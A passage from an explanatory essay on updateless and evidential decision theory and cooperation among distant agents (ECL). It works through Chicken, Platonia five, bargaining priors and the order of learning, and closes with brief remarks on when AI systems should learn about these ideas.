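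A reader commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks it is a big assumption in practice that an early decision to bind oneself has the same correlations as the later act it would secure. In the donation ladder, giving is worthwhile only if the correlation is above about 0.4. Suppose a player's decision to bind herself has a correlation of 0.5 with other players' decisions, but her later decision to give has a correlation of only 0.3. She should bind herself if she can. But if she never did, she can't justify giving by imagining that she had, because giving now is weaker evidence about what the others do.

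### Commitment or the ability to respond

Soto thinks the difficulty is more general. An agent can respond well to the facts if it lets its actions depend on a piece of information, but if it doesn't, it can keep commitments that benefit it in other possible situations or that influence those who predict it. Soto argues that no agent can have the full benefit of both policies, and that the better one in a given case depends on the agent's prior.

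He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver gets 2 if only the other swerves, −2 if only she swerves, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver who is 90% sure that the other will swerve expects 0.8 from driving straight and −0.2 from swerving, so she commits to driving straight. If the other driver starts with the same belief, they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid the crash, but if others know this about her, they can commit first and make her swerve.

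Soto argues that an agent can't keep the advantage of ignoring information without relying on its prior, even if it gathers all the information first and then decides which parts to use. If that decision depends on the information, the agent has already lost the advantage, and otherwise it is relying on its prior. Different updateless agents may also have different priors, and so may commit to policies that work badly together. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems could all step behind approximately the same veil of ignorance to trade with one another.

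Incompatible priors could spoil a compromise even between distant civilisations, which can't crash into one another. This can happen in the square-root model with equal numbers of A-agents and B-agents, whose policies correlate perfectly. Suppose the A-agents start from a prior on which the two sides are equally common, so they give half their resources to art, the B-agents' cause. The B-agents start from a prior on which A-agents are only a quarter as common as B-agents, so they give about 6% to relieving suffering, the A-agents' cause. For each A-agent, the A-agents' cause gets about 0.95 units, less than the 1 unit it would have had without a compromise, while the B-agents' cause gets about 1.68. Both sides chose an updateless policy, but the A-agents made a bad deal because they expected the B-agents to start from the same prior.

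Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since their policies already specify how to respond to it. Soto agrees that they can take in any information, but says they must still decide in advance how their actions will depend on it, and their prior may lead them to decide badly. This seems right to me. Yudkowsky's objection shows that an updateless agent does well by the standards of its own prior, whereas Soto worries that the prior might be poor or differ from other agents' priors.

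Another reader proposes that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and they could still cooperate in ordinary cases like Newcomb's problem. The reader accepts that they would do badly if Omega often used digits of pi instead of coins. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and points out that other agents may not follow the same rule. For ECL, the proposal would mean giving up the logical prior, so Ada would no longer have to imagine that she hadn't worked out how easy each set of values is to serve. But she would still need some other way to set aside what she knows about her own values.

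### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent could also keep its commitments while allowing itself to correct its prior. Macé and colleagues develop this idea for agents that have failed to consider some important possibility. They call an agent *closed-minded* if it sticks to its original plan when it thinks of something new. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the new possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions allow.

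Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her policy and moves first. Alice has considered only sensible opponents, who will swerve if they predict that she would drive straight at them. So she plans to drive straight whatever happens. Then her opponent drives straight, and she realizes that some opponents might be crazy and do so whatever they predict. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have thought crazy opponents were before the game began. If they were likely enough, the best policy is to swerve when the other driver doesn't, so she swerves.

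Other agents can exploit this. A sensible opponent who predicts that Alice will reconsider can drive straight in order to make her think of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They still prefer the open-minded policy. The danger is much smaller in ECL, because a distant agent can't bring a new possibility to Ada's attention.

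Open-mindedness of this kind would change which values a compromise includes, but it wouldn't release someone who turned out to lose by it. Suppose Ada agreed to a compromise between relief of suffering and art, then realised that some civilisations might care mainly about wilderness. She would revise her prior to include them and might give them a share of her resources. But she couldn't reduce Bo's share merely because she learned that he can do nothing for her, since she had considered that possibility from the start. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their own values.

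Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* goes further by describing a condition called Eventual Learning. Under this condition, an agent always follows the updateless rule, but from a prior that gradually takes in its observations. At any time, the agent may ignore recent evidence when choosing a policy, but every observation eventually becomes part of the prior. Such an agent stops obeying the lizards once it has known for long enough that it lives on Earth. It also eventually stops paying an Omega that keeps asking for money over the same coin flip.

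Demski does not insist that rational agents must satisfy the condition. He discusses an obvious objection, that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to change itself now so that it won't. In 2024 he replied that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. He and his colleagues have since proved this, but only under strong assumptions. He also replies that we may not know which prior we should use. If the designers of an AI system had narrowed the right prior down to two candidates, one of them disastrous, they would want the system to find out which was right rather than average the two forever. People trying to work out their own priors are in a similar position.

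Under Eventual Learning, Ada might help Bo for a while, as if she still didn't know their positions. But her position is a fact like any other, so it would eventually enter her prior, and she would then stop helping. The condition sets no deadline, so this could happen after a day or after a thousand years. If updatelessness is meant to make known losers keep their side of a bargain, this version does so only temporarily.

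*Geometric UDT* reaches a similar result in a different way. Its bargain uses the outcome of ordinary updating as the baseline for measuring gains, so no hypothesis can end up with less expected utility than updating would have given it. Demski calls the resulting weights a "fair prior", in contrast to the agent's honest prior. But as he had noted in the earlier essay, the person who meets Omega after tails gains nothing by paying, so a bargain about that case alone gives her no reason to pay. She might agree to pay as part of a larger package that also benefited her.

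The same holds for Ada if her actual position and the reverse position are separate hypotheses. Helping Bo would lose 1 unit under the first, so the deal would be unacceptable under that hypothesis. She would have to help him only if a single hypothesis covered both positions, because the expected gain of 10 in one could then outweigh the loss of 1 in the other. Whether she owes Bo anything would therefore depend on how someone had divided up the possibilities, and that division is no easier to justify than the choice of a prior.

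## Positions between the two standpoints

Someone who finds these objections convincing can refuse to imagine herself with other people's values and still be updateless about some facts, so she doesn't have to judge every bargain by everything she knows when it comes up. There are at least three ways to do this, or to get some of the same benefits without being updateless.

### Committing from present knowledge

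An agent can commit to the policy that looks best by its present beliefs and actual values before it learns more. Oesterheld shows how valuable this can be with Platonia five, a game he adapts from Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike. Each may send a telegram with their own name on it. If exactly five do, those five get $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The players can't communicate or share the prize.

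If nothing distinguishes the players, a firm decision to reply would produce 20 telegrams and a firm decision not to would produce none. They do best by randomising. If each replies with probability *p*, the chance of exactly five replies is

15,504 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵,

where 15,504 is the number of ways to pick five people out of 20. This is highest when *p* is 1/4, which gives the group about a 20% chance of success and each player about a 5% chance of a billion dollars.

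Now suppose a postscript tells the players that they are on a numbered list and that each player's number is on the back of her letter. Before turning the letter over, a player can resolve to reply only if her number is between 1 and 5. If everyone does this, exactly five people reply, and each player's chance of winning rises to 25%. The players have to choose the same five numbers without talking, so each wants to pick what the others pick. The numbers 1 to 5 are a Schelling point, a choice that stands out as obvious, unlike 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12.

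This rule is much harder to agree on after the players have looked at their numbers. No. 3 likes it, but No. 12 would get nothing from it, whereas randomising gave her a 5% chance. If Nos. 1 to 5 all reply and the other fifteen each randomise as before, the chance that exactly five people reply falls to about 1.3%.

The commitment doesn't require a common scale of utility or an imagined identity. Each player expects to gain by her own values, and the only thing she treats as unknown is a number she really hasn't seen. Oesterheld describes a more speculative case among civilisations, where there may be a hidden way to reprogram parts of the universe. The method uses up a shared resource, so only one civilisation needs to find it. Each civilisation should decide at random whether to search, and they should all agree beforehand whose values the finder will serve, because a civilisation that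 has already found the method may be tempted to stop compromising.

An early commitment can protect more when more is still unknown. Oesterheld doubts that the weights in the compromise would shift much after cooperators had accounted for a few basic factors. To justify a large shift, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions that cooperators face everywhere else and how those decisions affect each set of values. She would learn little about the rest of the universe from finding that the weights work against her values in her own part of it. Many relevant questions are also unsettled, such as whether fundamental physics contains suffering and whether anyone can create new universes in a laboratory.

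That is hard to reconcile with Gloor's objection that people can already guess whether their values would do well. He lists several differences between values that they could base a guess on, including how common a set of values is, how many others know about it and how easy it is to benefit.

Gloor and Oesterheld may both be right, because they are talking about different information. The differences on Gloor's list are presumably among Oesterheld's basic factors, so it is too late to commit in ignorance of them. We can still commit before we know how the unsettled questions will turn out. A rough guess about the answers need not ruin the bargain. A Platonia player who is 90% sure that her number is above 5 should still commit to the rule, because a 10% chance of winning is better than 5%. In the square-root example where one side has a hundred times the other's resources, a side expects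 to gain from equal weights as long as its chance of being the rich one is below about 75%.

But if Oesterheld is right that the weights will hardly change, there is also little to gain by fixing them early. Committing now is most valuable when new information could change the weights a lot in a direction nobody can yet predict. It doesn't help with bargains that current knowledge already rules out. For example, Ada knows that she can help Bo and that he can't help her, so she wouldn't now want to make any commitment that includes him.

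An evidential reasoner may also make a narrower commitment than Oesterheld's general promise to be updateless about everything she learns from now on. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers what kind of successor an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would choose. Alice and Bob each hand over to a successor, which will then decide whether to pay $1 to give the other side $10. Each can choose a successor that never pays or an updateless one that uses its maker's prior. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does. Two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike, but Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's, and that he has a 50% chance of choosing the updateless kind.

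An updateless successor would pay, because it calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Alice still does better to choose the successor that never pays. Bob's successor is equally likely to send her $10 either way, so she expects $5 instead of $4. Finnveden suspects that, more generally, an evidential agent would want its successor to help those with whom the agent itself was correlated when it chose the successor, whatever correlations the successor has.

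### Honouring a commitment one should have made

Gloor goes a little further and proposes that people commit now to acting as if they had made whatever earlier commitments would have been rational.

Gloor's proposal would help a Platonia player who saw the number 12 on the back of her letter before she realized that the numbers could be useful. Given what she now knows, the rule about Nos. 1 to 5 is worth nothing to her. Under the proposal, she asks whether it would have been rational to adopt the rule before she looked. It would have been, because the rule would have given her a 25% chance instead of 5%, so she doesn't reply. Her earlier self is the one who has to expect a gain, based on what she knew then.

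A similar question comes up in the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 FAQ that answers objections to ECL. Civilisations that succeed in building superintelligent AI that shares their values could devote some of their resources to the values of those that fail. One co-author finds it plausible that we should take part in such a deal, but is unsure whether we have to commit before we know which group we are in. Perhaps a civilisation that succeeded would see afterwards that this had been the right policy and follow it anyway. Gloor's proposal is a way to make that happen.

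But an agent also needs a reason to adopt the proposal. If she adopts it before she has worked out whom it favours, she has the usual reason to commit early, and the proposal extends her commitment to facts she has learned but whose implications she hasn't yet seen. If she already knows that she is on the losing side, she would be honouring a promise she never made, with nothing to gain from it. The proposal is therefore most useful after she learns a fact but before she understands what it means for the bargain. Even then, when she decides what her earlier self should have done, she may already know how much she would lose under each answer, and she could easily persuade herself that the commitment would have been a mistake.

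The proposal also makes a person's obligations depend on her history. Suppose one person understood decision theory first and then discovered that her side had little to gain from a compromise, while another made the same discoveries in the opposite order. Only the first had a chance to commit before knowing how little her side would gain. Although they now have the same values and knowledge, only the first has any obligation to compromise. Like a commitment made today, the proposal gives up any gains that depend on people not knowing their own values.

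### Choosing how to decide

An agent can also make a broader choice without setting anything aside. To find an act that agents in very different situations can share, Finnveden treats "decide what to do by this procedure" as an act in its own right, and asks how strongly one agent's choice of procedure is correlated with other agents' choices. The procedure he proposes goes roughly like this:

1. Consider all the other agents who are deciding what to do, and look for a joint policy that gives each of them, and you, something to do.
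2. Accept a policy only if you expect it to be better for your values than simply pursuing them. To judge this, estimate how much more likely the others are to use a similar procedure if you use it.
3. Accept it only if every other participant would also expect to gain, judging by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how far its choice is evidence about yours and everyone else's.
4. Among the policies that remain, prefer one that leaves no mutual gains unused and shares them fairly. It should also be easy for others to find, or else still work if others settle on a slightly different one.

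You then do your part of the joint policy. If the agents saw no correlation between their choices, the joint policy would have each agent pursue its own values. The inequalities for paperclip and staple maximisers come from applying the second and third steps to two large groups.

Finnveden expects a strong correlation because the argument for the procedure doesn't depend on anything specific to the agent who uses it. It applies to anyone who wants to do better by their own values, whatever those values are and whatever they can do for others. The argument still requires that agents with different values make correlated choices of procedure. DiGiovanni would presumably doubt that too, since he suspects that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values.

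Although abstract, the procedure belongs to the updated standpoint, because every participant must expect to gain according to the beliefs it actually holds. If the agents in the cake game use it on day one, they can choose the day-one plan. If they use it after learning that the machine makes vanilla, they can choose the swap, but the day-one plan now fails the second step for agent 1. Ada won't help Bo unless doing so is evidence that somebody else will help her, and the first player on the donation ladder keeps her $2. So the procedure can use whatever ignorance the agents have, but it rules out every bargain in which someone is known to lose.

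*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes a simpler choice of the same kind, which is to commit from now on to doing one's best for the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. According to its authors, it wouldn't matter that these agents have very different concrete options as long as three conditions hold:

- The commitment is a natural one that many different agents would think of.
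- Agents are able to make commitments of this kind.
- They are all in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

The authors are optimistic about all three, but they know of unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

A reader doubts that people can meet the last two conditions. Someone can intend to help other values without making her future self help them. When an opportunity comes, her future self will face a particular act that is good for others' values and bad for her own. Going ahead would be evidence about agents facing similar acts, but it may not be evidence about agents still deciding whether to make the abstract commitment. She could try to influence her future self more crudely, for example by spending time among people with different values. But the more specific her plan is, the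 fewer distant agents face a similar decision. The reader is not confident in this argument, but there is a real gap between what an idealised agent can promise and what a person can.

Both proposals compare cooperation with some default, and agents can disagree about what the default is. The FAQ gives the example of an agent that can pay $1 to give you $10, give you $1 at no cost to itself, or give you nothing. If you assume that it would give you the free $1 by default, its cooperation is worth $9 to you. If it treats giving nothing as the default, it will think it is offering you $10. You may then also disagree about how much you would have to do in return for your acts to count as equivalent.

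The choice of default can undermine the procedure altogether, as Finnveden shows with the game in which Ivy and Jon can benefit each other at Kit's expense.

| | Ivy | Jon | Kit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Ivy and Jon press | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All press | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |
| All press, and Ivy and Jon send Kit $2 each | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 |
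| All press, and Ivy and Jon send Kit $0.75 each | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 | $3 |

If nobody presses by default, the procedure has to leave each of the three players with more than nothing, such as $1 each. But Ivy can reason that if she cooperates with Jon and ignores Kit, Jon will probably do the same, and she will get $2. Jon can reason the same way. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely than the one his own procedure recommends, unless the game is part of a wider setting where treating people fairly matters.

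Kit then has no reason to follow the procedure. It was supposed to appeal to her because the others probably wouldn't cooperate if she didn't, but their cooperation costs her $2, so she would prefer that they didn't. She might do better to assume that Ivy and Jon will press their buttons whatever she does. Then, if her pressing is evidence that they will send her some money, she can hope to lose $1.50 instead of $2, and they gain another 25 cents each. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this default into a general procedure, or whether Kit could reasonably believe that her pressing is evidence of a payment. The same problem could arise in ECL whenever two value systems cooperate on something that a third opposes.

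### Why the order of learning matters

Because updated agents can only use the ignorance they actually have, the order in which they learn things can determine which deals they make. Oesterheld sums up the lesson of his devious postal worker example as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The postal worker does harm only because he reveals his prediction before the player has irrevocably handed in her card. If he had waited until afterwards, all twenty players could have cooperated and received $38 each. Good news would have done just as much harm, because a player who hears that all nineteen others are cooperating expects $43 if she defects and $38 if she cooperates, so she defects.

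Updated players who foresaw the conversation would pay to avoid it. Suppose their decisions about how to post their cards are perfectly correlated. They all defect and get $5 each if they go to the post office, but they all cooperate and get $38 each if they use a postbox. Each would therefore pay up to $33 to use the postbox.

Distant agents may already be in the position of someone who has heard the prediction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility that distant superintelligences know everything about us and our actions. If so, their own actions would give them no further evidence about what we do.

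But some information about other agents is worth buying. Finnveden considers agents who can't observe or predict one another's choices and who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Suppose Alice and Bob think their correlation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. In the first case, paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to each of them, and in the second it is worth −$0.70. Without knowing which is true, each expects to lose $0.10 by paying, so neither pays. If each can find out first and pay only when the correlation is high, each expects to gain $0.25, so they should both buy the information if it costs less than that.

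Unlike the postal worker's information, this information doesn't reduce the correlation on average. Before learning it, Alice estimates the correlation at 0.3, which is the average of 0.5 and 0.1. If she had learned what Bob was going to do, her correlation with him would have fallen to zero whatever he had chosen. Finnveden proves that, as long as nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choice, the only information that can lower the expected correlation is the choice itself or something it causes.

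The results are stranger when the correlations go only one way, which can result from the order of learning. Imagine Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, each learning what the person on their right has done before choosing. Each person's choice is then little evidence about the person on their right, but it can still be good evidence about the person on their left. Suppose each sees a correlation of 0.5 between their own choice and that of the person on their left (Alice with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Alice), and no correlation with the person on their right. Each can pay $1 to give $3 to either of the others.

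If Alice gives to Bob, that is evidence that Bob gives to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she gives to Carol, that is evidence that Bob gives to Alice, so she expects to gain 50 cents. She should therefore help Carol, who can expect to influence her, rather than Bob, whom she can expect to influence. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reaches the same conclusion.

The same goes for what Alice should try to find out. Suppose each correlation of 0.5 stands for an even chance of perfect correlation or none, and Alice can pay 10 cents to learn which it is. If she checks whether her choice correlates with Bob's and helps Carol only if it does, she expects to gain just 15 cents. Her policy is evidence that Bob runs the corresponding check on Carol, and half the time that check will lead him to send Alice nothing. If she instead checks whether Carol's choice correlates with hers,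 she expects to gain 90 cents. Bob's corresponding check is whether Alice's choice correlates with his, so he helps her in exactly the cases where her policy is evidence about his.

Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling. It is less odd when correlations are the same in both directions, because the two checks are then equivalent.

He identifies two main dangers for updated evidential agents that keep learning. An agent's later self may be correlated with different people, and so may help people whom the agent has no reason to help now. The later self may also learn too much about its bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 1 unit of resources while the other gets none, and *x* units spent on a cause are worth √*x*. Without a deal, each expects 0.5. If they agree that whoever gets the resources will split them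 equally between the two causes, each expects about 0.71. But someone who already knows they have the resources won't agree to this deal, because they would get 1 without it.

Finnveden suggests a remedy by comparing ECL to a market. When traders investigate how their goods can be used, the goods are more likely to go to the people who value them most, which benefits the market as a whole. But their discoveries also change what each trader's own goods are worth to others, and so how much she can buy. This second effect only redistributes wealth, and risk-averse traders would rather avoid it. It might therefore be best for everyone to commit to their current view of how bargaining power is distributed before investigating. Finnveden stresses that he hasn't shown this to be optimal, though it is the right order in the cake game.

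Concern about the order of learning has led to conflicting suggestions about AI. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden worries that people could learn too much too early, or make unwise commitments because they think they are in a race to commit first. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* instead points out that we may have to make some commitments early, because our choices may become weaker evidence about others' choices over time. In the comments, one of its authors suggests making future AI systems aware of ECL early, so that they don't weaken their correlations with other agents before they have worked out how to cooperate. The same author adds that correlation or updatelessness may not work in a way that creates any hurry, and that even if it does, the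 loss from waiting may be negligible.
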